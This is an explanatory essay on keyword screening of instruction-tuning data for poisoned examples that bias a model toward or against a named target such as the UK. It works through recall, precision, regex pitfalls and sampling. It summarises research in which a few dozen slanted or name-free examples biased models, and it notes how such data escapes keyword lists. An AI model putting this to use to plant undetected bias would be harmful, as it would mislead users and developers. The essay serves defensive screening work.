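# Keyword screening of training data for bias toward a named target: what it finds, what it flags wrongly and what it cannot see

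## What a keyword screen looks for

Keyword screening means searching a language model's training data for particular names and words, so that somebody can read or remove the texts that contain them. Developers often use it to keep whole subjects out of a model. It is also the simplest check for training data that will make the model favour or disparage one person, country, company or group.

Suppose a developer receives 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers from an outside supplier and wants to know whether training on them will make a model favour the United Kingdom. The size is realistic, since Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023, was trained on the same number of pairs, written by an OpenAI model. At a minute a pair, one person would need about five months of full-time work to read them all, and most would be on unrelated subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. So the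 developer searches for "United Kingdom", "Britain" and "British" and reads the pairs that match.

### How training data can bias a model

A language model gets most of its general ability from pre-training, in which it learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as adapting a pre-trained model to specific tasks or to a particular domain. Each training example usually pairs an instruction ("summarise the following article") with a good answer, and training adjusts the model until its answers resemble those in the data. Developers often get these pairs from other people or organisations. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain of public repositories and outside vendors in which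 the data may not have been verified.

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has put in the data to make the model behave in a way its developer does not want. It can be a fluent, sensible answer to an ordinary question, and an attacker may not need many. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, swapped 52 slanted examples about Joe Biden into Alpaca's training data, one in every thousand. The model's answers about Biden went from 0% negative to 40% negative. Our developer could be looking for examples that rare, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

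Targeted bias is a trained model's tendency to favour or disparage one target entity, whether a person, an organisation, a country, a religion or a group. A model that is negative about everything does not have targeted bias. The research goes back at least to *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021), which made summarising models write positive summaries of any text that named a chosen person or organisation. By 2023 several groups were using instruction data to create targeted bias instead. Wan and colleagues tied James Bond and Joe Biden to positive sentiment, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) made models mention McDonald's more often.

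The McDonald's experiment counted how many answers contained the brand's name and did not measure whether those answers were favorable. Frequent mentions are presumably worth something to a restaurant chain, but they are different from praise. A developer worried about "bias toward the United Kingdom" ought to decide whether the worry is about frequent mentions or favorable treatment.

### The lexical screen and why developers use it

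A lexical screen checks only the words or characters in a text, without interpreting it. It nearly always uses a keyword list, which contains the target's names, its aliases ("UK") and perhaps associated terms, such as "Westminster", that suggest the target without naming it. The screen flags any text that contains an entry from the list. The developer may then delete the flagged texts, read them, or pass them to a slower check.

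The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to read each text and decide whether to flag it. A judge can in principle recognise a paraphrase or a sneer, but it takes more computation. He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *CascadeFilter* that a capable model run on every document has to process the whole of each one, even when a short passage would be enough to decide. A developer with the resources to train on 52,000 short pairs could probably have a judge read them too, but pre-training corpora run to hundreds of millions of documents or more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep hazardous biology out of a model and began with what they call "simple string lookups", which run on ordinary processors and are easy to divide among many machines. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few listed terms to need further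 review.

Repeatability is a less obvious advantage. The same list, matched by the same rules against the same texts, gives the same flags every time. LLM judges can change their verdicts between runs even with their temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model's verdicts flipped 2.8% of the time between repeated trials and another's 7.9%, probably because of small variations in how the provider's servers do the arithmetic. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges from the Gemini and Claude families and found flip rates from 0.13% to between 5% and 10%, rising to around 40% on close calls. Those judges evaluated models' answers, which is a less clear-cut task than deciding whether a text refers to Britain, so the figures may well overstate the problem for screening. Still, a developer who screens the same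 data twice and gets different flags would have to explain the difference.

A keyword list is also easy to inspect. Anyone can read it, see that "Great Britain" is missing and add it. When the screen flags a text, the developer can identify the word that triggered it. A judge's verdict can also come with a reason, but nobody can check that reason against a list.

### Recall, precision and false positive rate

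None of this shows that the screen finds the right texts. To check that, someone has to read a sample and decide which texts the screen should have flagged. Suppose the developer reads 1,000 of the pairs and finds that 40 refer to the United Kingdom in some way, while the screen flags 50 of the same 1,000. Each text then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it refers to the United Kingdom and whether the screen flagged it.

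| | Refers to the UK | Does not refer to the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 940 (true negatives) |

Recall, sometimes called coverage, is the share of relevant texts that the screen flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are relevant, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant texts that the screen flags, here 20 out of 960, or about 2%.

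People often confuse the last two. Here the screen wrongly flags only 2% of the irrelevant texts, but those 20 texts make up 40% of everything it flags. That is because there are far more irrelevant texts than relevant ones, and the share of wrong flags grows as relevant texts become rarer.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. A developer can estimate precision by reading only the flagged texts, but to count the 10 misses, they have to read the 950 texts that the screen didn't flag.

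Lengthening the list tends to raise recall and lower precision, so the choice depends on whether missed examples or false flags do more harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, deliberately put recall first because its authors needed to be confident that most such writing had been removed. Our developer is in a similar position, since checking a wrongly flagged recipe for Yorkshire pudding wastes only a minute, while missing a few dozen slanted examples could defeat the purpose of the search if that many are enough to bias a model.

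All three measures depend on which texts the screen is meant to find. In the table, these are texts that refer to the United Kingdom. Suppose the developer instead wants texts that favour the United Kingdom, and only 6 of the 30 true positives do. The same keyword list still flags the same 50 texts, but precision falls to 6 out of 50, or 12%. Recall is unknown until someone checks the other 950 texts for any that favour the United Kingdom.

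### Mention, attitude and effect

The developer might want to know three things about a text, which are easy to confuse: whether it mentions the target, whether it expresses an attitude to the target, and whether training on it will change the model's attitude. Keyword matching provides evidence only about the first, and that evidence is imperfect. For example, "She moved to New Britain, Connecticut" contains "Britain" but has nothing to do with the country, while "The Prime Minister took the train back to London" concerns the country but contains none of the developer's three search terms.

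Researchers who study opinion in text have long distinguished mentioning a target from having an attitude toward it, which they call stance. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, paired tweets with targets and had people label each pair. A tweet in their collection may not refer to its target, and any opinion it expresses may be about something else. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) also treats unmentioned targets as a normal part of detecting stance. In its example, the target is Barack Obama, and it cautions that a person can be against Mitt Romney without being in favour of Obama.

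Adding cheerful and angry words to the keyword list does not solve this problem. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which names its target and sounds cheerful but is plainly hostile. Mohammad and colleagues found that knowing whether a tweet's language was positive or negative helped a program classify stance, but was not enough alone. Finding no stance in a text also does not show that its writer has none. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier literature that such a text may not contain enough information to tell.

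An LLM judge is better suited than a keyword screen to measuring attitude. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to speak badly of one famous individual, then had a judge label each answer negative, neutral or positive toward that person, with a fourth label for answers that did not discuss the person. The fourth label keeps answers about other subjects from being counted as neutral toward the person. One answer they print, to a question about Tesla's factories, complains about "the owner" and his erratic management. The quoted lines never name him, so a search for his name would miss them. The judge can also be wrong, as He and colleagues say of the strong model they use as a reference.

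Keyword matches are an even weaker guide to how the data will affect a trained model. The clearest evidence is a control experiment by Yan and colleagues. They wrote instructions that call for discussion of Joe Biden, such as a request to analyse his health care plan, and made two versions of the training data, one with ordinary answers to these instructions and one with answers slanted against him. The slanted version contained 520 poisoned pairs, or 1% of the data. The researchers then gave each trained model 200 new instructions about Biden and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the replies. The model trained on ordinary answers gave one negative reply (0.5%), compared with none from the original Alpaca and 44.5% from the model trained on slanted answers. A search of the instructions for "Biden" would return the same matches from both versions, because only the answers differ, so it could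 not distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

Even judging a text's attitude perfectly would not be enough to predict its effect, which also depends on the model. With the same proportion of slanted examples, Yan and colleagues raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but about abortion only from 10% to 32%. They guess that the model had seen a great deal of argument about abortion in pre-training and comparatively little about OpenAI, a newer subject, so there was less to override. I find that plausible, though they did not test it. Models can also favor a target from the start. Before anyone tampered with Alpaca, 82.5% of its answers about Biden were already positive. A developer who finds a newly trained model positive about some politician may therefore be wrong to blame the new data, and has to compare the model's answers before and after training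 to find out.

Four invented responses show that the three questions can have different answers for the same text. The target is again the United Kingdom. The last column is a judgement about what training on many such responses would do, since a single one would seldom matter.

| Answer in the training data | Names the UK? | Favours the UK? | Likely to shift the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The United Kingdom consists of four countries." | Yes | No | Hardly |
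| "To the United Kingdom, the finest country on earth!" | Yes | Yes | Probably not much |
| "Westminster settled this sensibly years ago. Other capitals are still catching up." | No | Yes | Quite possibly |
| "Pack a raincoat and take the earlier train." | No | No | Possibly |

The geography answer is like the ordinary answers about Biden, which had little effect on the model. If the toast was written for an instruction that asked for a speech by a patriotic character, the instruction called for the praise, and the model would most likely learn how to write a toast. The instructions for the slanted answers about Biden had not asked for hostility, but the model learned to supply it anyway. The remark about Westminster is closer to that case if the instruction was a neutral question about pensions. The developer's three search terms would miss this remark.

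Suppose the raincoat answer came from a model that was already strongly biased toward the United Kingdom, and that the developer's data contain thousands of equally bland answers from it. Researchers have trained models on roughly this kind of text, with the target's name absent, and in some cases the new model acquired the same bias.

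## How keyword lists are written and matched

Researchers who want to train a model on text that never names the target need a keyword list to filter out text that does. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it answer Alpaca's instructions. They then discarded every answer that matched their keyword list for that target. They printed all four lists, which are good examples because the researchers were trying hard to catch every reference to the target.

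According to the paper, each list has about 100 entries, though the UK list is much longer. Every entry is a regular expression, a pattern written in what Kuchling calls "a tiny, highly specialized programming language" (*Regular Expression HOWTO*). An entry can be an ordinary word or a pattern that matches several variants. For example, `scones?` on the UK list matches both "scone" and "scones" because the question mark makes the "s" optional.

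Draganov and colleagues used the lists to discard answers, and each answer discarded by mistake lost them only one training example out of tens of thousands. Our developer has 52,000 pairs to check and has to read whatever the list flags, so an entry that made sense for the researchers could waste weeks of the developer's time.

### Names, spellings and aliases

All four lists contain the target's name in several forms. The Stalin list includes the first names Joseph, Josef and Iosif, and the UK list accepts "United Kingdom" with or without the space. Any developer would include these entries, and they cause few false hits, though the Reagan entry `ronald\w+`, which means "ronald" followed by more letters, also matches the name of the footballer Ronaldo.

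Many entries in this layer add no coverage. The Reagan list has "president reagan", "reagan library", "reagan administration" and seven or eight more like them, but any text that matches one of these already matches plain "reagan". The number of entries on a list is therefore a poor measure of how much it will find.

Aliases help more, since a text can discuss Reagan at length as "the Gipper" or Stalin as "Uncle Joe", but they are less reliable than names. The Stalin list includes "man of steel", which in most English text means Superman, and the UK list includes "GB", which computer manuals use for gigabytes.

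Banks have the same difficulty when they compare customers' names with the US government's sanctions lists. In its *Clarification on Specially Designated Nationals alias screening*, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, defines a "weak AKA" as a broad or generic alias likely to produce many false hits, such as a nickname, nom de guerre or unusually common acronym. OFAC lists these aliases anyway because sanctioned people use them and they can help to confirm a possible match. In its answers to common questions, OFAC also allows firms to leave weak aliases out of their screening if they judge the risk acceptable.

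A keyword list could grade its entries in the same way. A match on "GB" alone would not flag a text, but it would count as supporting evidence if the text also contained "London". The four lists in *Phantom Transfer* have no grades, so a match on any entry was enough to discard the answer.

### People, places and events

The next entries name people close to the target. Reagan's list has his wife, Nancy; his first chief of staff, James Baker; and his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig. Stalin's list has Lenin, Trotsky, Molotov and Beria. These entries match texts that discuss a government without naming its leader.

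For a country, this layer could be extended indefinitely. The UK list has 15 writers, from Shakespeare to J. K. Rowling, but no Brontës, and it missed the answer "Charlotte Bronte" to a question about who wrote *Jane Eyre*. Many of the people are also listed by surname alone, and some surnames have other meanings: "newton" is a unit of force, "constable" is a police rank and "turner" is someone who works a lathe.

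When the target is a country, the names of places and institutions probably add the most matches to a keyword list. "London" catches the earlier sentence about the Prime Minister's train, which the developer's three search terms missed, and "westminster" catches the remark about pensions. The list also includes Whitehall, the Thames, the BBC and the NHS. But place names can also match text about other places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, or Manchester, New Hampshire. The Stalin list includes "georgia", where he was born, but in an American dataset that word will mostly refer to the state.

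Long slogans rarely occur by accident, so a text containing "tear down this wall" or "morning in America" is very likely about Reagan, although the entries miss paraphrases. Some entries for events are also specific, such as "Iran-Contra", but "assassination attempt", also on the Reagan list, fits dozens of politicians. One entry narrows a loose phrase by matching "star wars" only if "defense" or "initiative" comes later, which separates Reagan's missile programme from most writing about the films.

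### General vocabulary

The remaining entries are everyday words. The UK list has "lovely", "brilliant", "terribly", "king" and "mercury", the last presumably for the singer Freddie Mercury. The Stalin list has "iron", "order", "power", "weak" and "buckwheat", the Reagan list has "tax", "freedom", "market" and "flag", and the Catholicism list has "grace", "creation" and "blessing". The Stalin list also has a group headed "Authoritarian language patterns" that includes "must be" and "must have", which would flag many sentences in an ordinary instruction manual.

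These words suited the data being screened. The model that wrote the answers was instructed to fill them with love for the UK, so a "lovely" in its output could well result from that instruction. In a supplier's ordinary data, nearly every "lovely" comes from an unrelated description, such as one of a garden, so the same entry is much less precise.

Some entries look like additions the researchers made after reading the model's output. The Stalin list contains "FiveYearPlan" and "IronWill" as single words, which resemble passwords, and Alpaca includes prompts that ask for passwords. One password the list did not catch was "Vostok77". Adding terms found by reading a sample is a sensible way to improve a list, but those terms may be of little use on anyone else's data.

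### How a program matches an entry

A developer has to decide which parts of each example to search. *Phantom Transfer* apparently searched only the answers, since its pro-Catholic data still contain a question about the force on "a 1 kg mass", although "mass" is on the keyword list. Our developer should search the instructions too, because an answer to an instruction about Britain's railways can complain about "the trains" without naming the country.

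**Unicode normalisation** comes before the search. Computers can store "ë" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate character for the dots. The two look identical on screen but don't match when a program compares them. Normalisation converts both to one form but keeps the dots, so "Brontë" on a list would still miss "Bronte" unless the program also stripped accents.

The next choice is whether to match **letter case**. Draganov and colleagues ignored it, so "britain" and "BRITAIN" both match. But when case is ignored, a search for "Lent", the season before Easter, also matches the verb in "she lent me a book".

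The choice between substring and whole-word matching makes the largest difference. A substring search matches an entry's letters anywhere, even inside a longer word, so "Gori", Stalin's birthplace, matches "algorithm", "lent" matches "excellent", "iron" matches "environment" and "king" matches "cooking". A word boundary, written `\b`, prevents this by requiring a word to begin or end at that point. The Catholicism list has boundaries around "mass", which exclude "massive" but still allow a match on "mass" in a physics question.

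Most of the printed entries have no word boundaries, so a plain search with them would make all of these mistakes. The study probably did not make them, since one of the surviving pro-Catholic answers calls cats "graceful", and a substring search for "grace" would have removed it. The program may have added boundaries when it ran, which would explain why that answer was kept, but the paper does not specify this.

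Word boundaries also cause errors. The UK list has an entry meant for prices such as "50p", which matches any "p" with no letter after it. As a substring search, it also matches "help" and "map". With a boundary in front, it ignores those words but also misses "50p", because digits count as part of a word. The researchers used a shorter list to count how often trained models named the UK. Its entry for "U.K." has a boundary after the final full stop, which requires a letter or digit immediately afterwards, so the entry cannot match "The U.K. is an island nation".

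Listing several endings lets one entry cover related words. The Stalin entry `industr(?:y|ialization|ialize)` matches "industry", "industrialization" and "industrialize", but not "industrial" or "industries", because it doesn't list those endings.

Punctuation can also change an entry's meaning. In a regular expression, a full stop stands for any character unless a backslash precedes it. The Stalin list has "J.S." without backslashes, so it matches a J, any character, an S and any character, in that order. If case is ignored, it also matches the word "just".

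The Reagan and Stalin lists each also have a separate case-sensitive pattern for a few capitalised names. Most of these names are already on the main lists. The new ones are "Nancy" for Reagan, and "Soviet" and "Kremlin" on their own for Stalin. Requiring a capital prevents few false matches for "Nancy", because it is also a common first name and a city in France.

### Nine sentences by hand

The table shows how three keyword lists match nine invented sentences. The first, the names list, has the developer's original terms, "United Kingdom", "Britain" and "British". The second adds "UK", "U.K.", "GB" and "Brits". The third is the full UK list from *Phantom Transfer*, matched first as whole words and then as substrings. All the searches ignore case.

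| Sentence | About the UK? | Names | Names and aliases | Full list, whole words | Full list, substrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British voters went to the polls in July. | Yes | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| The UK left the European Union in 2020. | Yes | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Whitehall has delayed the report again. | Yes | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Britian won four medals on Saturday. | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Hit |
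| Le Royaume-Uni compte quatre nations. | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| The volcano is on New Britain, in Papua New Guinea. | No | False hit | False hit | False hit | False hit |
| The laptop has 16 GB of memory. | No | – | False hit | False hit | False hit |
| The astronomer took a lovely photograph of Mercury. | No | – | – | False hit | False hit |
| Keep stirring while the rice is cooking. | No | – | – | – | False hit |

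Each step to the right adds one correct hit and one false hit, but the numbers are equal because of the sentences chosen. In a real dataset, sentences about cooking rice far outnumber misspellings of "Britain", so the last step would add many more false hits than correct ones. Substring matching catches "Britian" only because the list contains "Brit", which also matches "celebrity".

### Homonyms, misspellings and other languages

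Rules about word boundaries and capital letters can't stop a search for "Britain" from matching "New Britain", because the name contains the whole word. A developer can write an exception for it. The UK list already has one exception, which stops "proper" (as in "a proper cup of tea") from matching when "noun" follows. Sanctions screeners also keep exceptions, in what OFAC calls a "false hit list" of people who triggered a match but were found, after a thorough review, not to be sanctioned. The software then suppresses the alert, provided that nothing else has triggered one. An exception for New Britain should likewise cancel only that match and leave the rest of the text open to the search, since the next paragraph may be about London.

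To catch misspellings, the developer can add common ones to the list or let the program accept words that differ from an entry by one letter. The second method finds "Regan" as a misspelling of "Reagan", but it also matches mentions of Donald Regan, who was Reagan's Treasury secretary, and of Regan, one of King Lear's daughters. Similarly, the entry "Wales" also matches "whales".

Other languages need their own entries. OFAC supplies names and aliases in non-Latin scripts, whereas the *Phantom Transfer* lists are almost entirely English. That was reasonable for answers to English instructions, but the Stalin list would miss "Сталин", the Russian spelling of his name. Even a correct translation may not be enough, because many languages change the form of a name. The UK list includes "cymru", the Welsh for Wales, but "in Wales" is "yng Nghymru", which does not contain it. Chinese has no spaces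 between words, so a rule that requires a word boundary on each side of a name will usually fail to match.

### Who decides what belongs on a list

Whoever writes a keyword list has to decide what counts as a reference to the target, which is often a matter of opinion. The UK list includes Oscar Wilde, who was born in Dublin when Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, and many readers would call him an Irish writer. The Catholicism list includes "God", "gospel" and "salvation", although Protestants use all three.

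The choice of associated terms can also favour one side's view of the target. Reagan's list includes freedom, patriotism, liberty and the bald eagle, which is roughly how an admirer would describe his politics. That suited researchers who were removing praise. The list does not include the air traffic controllers he fired for striking in 1981, which his critics still bring up. A developer looking for hostile texts would want that entry, but might not think of it without asking someone who dislikes Reagan.

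OFAC's reason for listing weak aliases suggests a stricter rule: a name belongs on the list if there is evidence that people use it for the target. This rule works well for nicknames but is harder to apply to "lovely", because other English speakers use the word as well as British people.

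## The arithmetic of searching for rare references

The trouble an entry like "lovely" causes depends on how rare the target is. The share of a dataset that refers to the target, called its base rate, is usually small. *Insider Training*, a 2025 paper by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the research programme LASR Labs, reports that the United Kingdom appears in 2.2% of Alpaca's samples and turkeys (the birds) in 0.1%. This means that about 1,144 of the 52,000 pairs refer to the UK and 52 to turkeys.

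### Why rare targets mean low precision

Call the base rate p, the recall R and the false positive rate F. Texts that refer to the target make up a share p of the dataset, and the screen flags a fraction R of them, so correct flags amount to pR. The other 1 − p of the texts are irrelevant, and the screen wrongly flags a fraction F of those, which adds (1 − p)F. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

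precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the developer's list finds 90% of the references and wrongly flags 5% of the irrelevant texts. A real list could do much better or worse.

| | United Kingdom | Turkeys |
|---|---|---|
| References in 52,000 pairs | 1,144 | 52 |
| Correct flags (R = 90%) | 1,030 | 47 |
| False flags (F = 5%) | 2,543 | 2,597 |
| Precision | 29% | 1.8% |

The two searches produce almost the same number of false flags, because nearly all the pairs are irrelevant to either target. The UK search has higher precision because it produces 22 times as many correct flags.

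A search with 1.8% precision can still be worth running. It leaves 2,644 pairs to read instead of 52,000, which at a minute each takes a little over a week of work instead of five months. But a developer who deleted every flagged pair unread would lose 55 irrelevant pairs for each reference to turkeys.

Better recall would hardly raise precision. If the list found all 52 references to turkeys, precision would rise from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false positive rate would nearly double it, to 3.5%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, which is 2% for the UK and 0.09% for turkeys. The first sounds achievable, but the second allows only about one false flag per 1,100 irrelevant texts. Any list that ignores case and contains "turkey" will have trouble reaching a rate that low in a dataset that mentions the country.

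A false positive rate measured on one dataset may also be wrong for another. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues tested a filter that removes samples containing unusually frequent words. They tuned it to flag 5% of clean samples in ordinary instruction data, but it flagged 11.2% of a different clean dataset, made of harmful requests that developers use to teach models to refuse. A version tuned to flag 10% flagged 77.6%. Keyword lists aren't tuned in quite this way, but their false positive rates also depend on the data. A UK list that rarely misfires on questions about spreadsheets will misfire much more often on travel writing. With a false positive rate of 11.2%, precision for the UK in the table would fall from 29% to 15%.

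### How false hits accumulate

An entry that wrongly matches one text in a thousand adds only about 50 minutes of reading for our developer, but a list may have a hundred such entries. If each entry wrongly matches a share f of the irrelevant texts, an irrelevant text escapes any one entry with probability 1 − f. If the entries also err independently, it escapes all k of them with probability (1 − f)^k, so the list wrongly flags a share 1 − (1 − f)^k of the irrelevant texts.

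If f is 0.1%, a list of ten entries wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant texts, a list of a hundred flags about 9.5%, and a list of five hundred flags 39%. In the search for the UK, a hundred such entries would produce over 4,800 false flags.

Real entries do not misfire independently. Long texts trigger more entries because they contain more words, and a travel article about New England may match "Cambridge", "Manchester" and "Worcester". When false hits fall in the same texts, the list flags fewer texts in total. The total for a hundred entries can range from 0.1%, if they all misfire on exactly the same texts, to 10%, if no two ever misfire on the same text. The independent figure of 9.5% is thus close to the worst case, and a real list with the same f will probably wrongly flag fewer texts.

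Entries also differ in how often they match irrelevant texts, which usually matters more. Suppose 99 entries each wrongly match one text in 10,000 and the hundredth, perhaps "order" or "power", wrongly matches 5%. Together they flag about 5.9% of the irrelevant texts, compared with about 1% without the hundredth. A developer can find such entries by having the program count each entry's matches before anyone starts reading.

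King, Lam and Roberts (*Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*) measured how precision changes as a keyword list grows. They mixed tweets about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing with earlier tweets that mentioned Boston for other reasons, and had a program rank words by how well they separated the two groups. They then added the words to a search one at a time, starting with the best. Precision tended to fall as the list got longer. When only 1% of the tweets were about the bombing, it dropped quickly after only a few words. They attribute this to a rare subject having fewer good keywords, so the search reaches the poor ones sooner.

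### Deciding whether to add a term

Whether to include a new term should therefore depend on what it adds to the flags the list already produces. Even a precise term may add nothing, as with "president reagan" on the Reagan list.

The following two examples from the search for the UK are invented. "Westminster" matches 60 pairs, of which the list has already flagged 45, mostly because they also contain "London". Of the other 15, nine concern British politics and six concern the Westminster dog show in New York, so the term adds nine references and six false hits. "Lovely" matches 400 pairs, 380 of them new. Only four of those refer to the UK, so the term adds 376 false hits, or 94 for each reference.

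The result depends on what is already on the list. "Westminster" would have seemed far more productive if the developer had added it before "London". After adding new entries, it is therefore worth retesting the old ones, since some may no longer contribute anything.

Comparing how common a word is in relevant and irrelevant texts helps find candidate words, but it can't replace this count. King and colleagues give the example of a word that appears in 5 of 10 relevant documents and 15 of 50 others. Their program would classify it as a sign of relevance, because 50% is more than 30%. In Alpaca, a word with those rates would match 572 references to the UK and more than 15,000 irrelevant pairs.

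### Sampling the unflagged texts

A developer can count the references a term adds by reading only the new flags. Finding out how many the whole list still misses requires reading unflagged texts, and in practice the developer can read only a sample of them. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which studies how to put error margins on such estimates, describes the standard method. The developer draws random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged texts and estimates how many relevant texts each group contains. Dividing the estimate for the flagged group by the total gives the share of relevant texts that the list flags.

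In the worked example for the UK, the list misses 114 references among 48,427 unflagged pairs, or about one in 425. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged pairs will typically contain two or three of them, but may well contain one or five. The true recall is 90%, but a developer who finds one missed reference in the sample will estimate about 48 misses and a recall of 96%, while one who finds five will estimate 242 misses and a recall of 81%. Precision is easier to estimate, since reading just 200 flagged pairs would usually be enough to get within about six percentage points.

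About one time in eleven, the sample of 1,000 will contain no misses, but this doesn't show that recall is 100%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, point out that surgeons who have never seen a certain complication may be tempted to conclude that its risk is zero. They recommend a formula often called the **rule of three**: if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n.

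If the true miss rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen texts contain no misses is (1 − q)^n. The largest q reasonably compatible with a sample with no misses is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

A clean sample of 1,000 therefore limits the miss rate to about 0.3%. In a pile of 50,000 unflagged texts, that still allows about 150 misses, nearly three times the 52 references to turkeys in all of Alpaca. A list that missed all 52 would pass this test about 35% of the time. To rule out five or more misses in a pile of that size, the developer would have to read about 22,500 texts without finding one, and a screen is meant to avoid that much reading.

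The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the developer's reader overlooks one indirect reference in five, the 1,000 texts count as only about 800, and the limit rises from 150 misses to 188.

Dividing the unflagged texts into categories can make the reading more productive. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research literature, used categories to check its own screening. A second reader re-read 122 of the 591 records that the reviewers had excluded, taking at least two from each of 41 categories of exclusion. After weighting the categories by size, the reviewers estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to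 8.4%. At that rate, about 21 of the 469 records that nobody re-read were wrongly excluded, with a range from 3 to 39. Our developer could likewise sample more heavily from pairs about history and travel than from pairs about arithmetic, as long as the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Another way to estimate how many references a search missed is to search twice with different keyword lists and measure how much the results overlap. Biologists call this **capture-recapture**. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord.

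Suppose one keyword list finds n1 references, another finds n2, and both find m of the same ones. The second list found m of the first list's n1 references, so its recall on those is m/n1. If its recall is the same on all other references, n2 is also m/n1 of the total, so the total is n1 × n2 / m.

For example, suppose a list of British names finds 800 references and a list of places and institutions finds 600, with 480 in common. The estimated total is 800 × 600 / 480, or 1,000. Together the lists have found 920 different references, so they have apparently missed 80, and their combined coverage is 92%. Webster and Kemp applied a refined version of the formula to a medical review in which one searcher had found 177 relevant papers and the other 265, with 171 in common. They estimated that the two searchers had missed about four.

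This estimate is weak because it assumes that the second list does equally well on references the first one missed. Suppose Alpaca contains 1,144 references to the UK, and 144 of them use no word from either list, like the earlier complaint about "the trains" when the developer searches only the answers. Neither list can find these 144, so they affect none of the three counts. The developer still calculates 92%, but the lists have found only 920 of the 1,144 references, or 80%. Webster and Kemp warn that when some items are much harder to find than others, both searchers will overestimate how thorough they have been.

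Milder forms of dependence have the same effect. An article that discusses Britain at length is likely to match both lists, while a passing allusion may match neither. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes the problem as common in public health and demography, where researchers use the method to count people.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, offer a way to show how much this could matter. They use an odds ratio, which compares the odds that the second list finds a reference when the first has found it with the odds when the first has missed it. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. In the example, both lists found 480 references, the first alone found 320 and the second alone found 120.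 The estimated number of misses is the odds ratio times 320 × 120 / 480, or 80 times the odds ratio. The 144 invisible references bring the true number of misses to 224, so the true odds ratio is 2.8. The three counts fit 2.8 exactly as well as they fit 1, so the developer cannot work out the odds ratio from them. The developer can instead choose a plausible range, perhaps from 1 to 4, and report that coverage is between 74% and 92%.

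Sometimes the estimated total is too high instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses a study that searched for citations by label and by name and found that only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. An author needs only one of the two, so the overlap was small, which inflated the estimate. Two lists of synonyms would have the same problem, since a writer who has said "the UK" has less reason to also say "Britain".

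Unchecked false hits also inflate the estimated total. If the second list had returned 400 irrelevant pairs as well as its 600 references, and the developer had counted all 1,000, the formula would have estimated 1,667 references instead of 1,000. So somebody has to read the hits before counting them. An LLM judge might complement a keyword list better than a second keyword list would, because it does not depend on particular words, though both could still miss a sufficiently obscure allusion.

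### Weighing a miss against a false hit

After estimating the misses, the developer has to decide how many to tolerate. Each version of the list has its own recall and false positive rate, and the combination the developer chooses is the screen's **operating point**. A practical way to choose it is to set a limit on how many irrelevant pairs to read for each additional reference found. "Westminster" produces less than one false hit per reference and belongs on almost any list. "Lovely" produces 94, so it stays on the list if the limit is 100 but not if it is 50.

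The effort spent on screening should depend on what a miss could do. Suppose an attacker had planted 52 slanted examples, as many as Yan and colleagues used to bias a model against Joe Biden. A keyword list that caught 90% of them would leave about five, and one that caught half would leave 26. Five may be too few to have much effect, but that would need testing. A list that finds 90% of ordinary references may also do much worse on examples designed to avoid attention.

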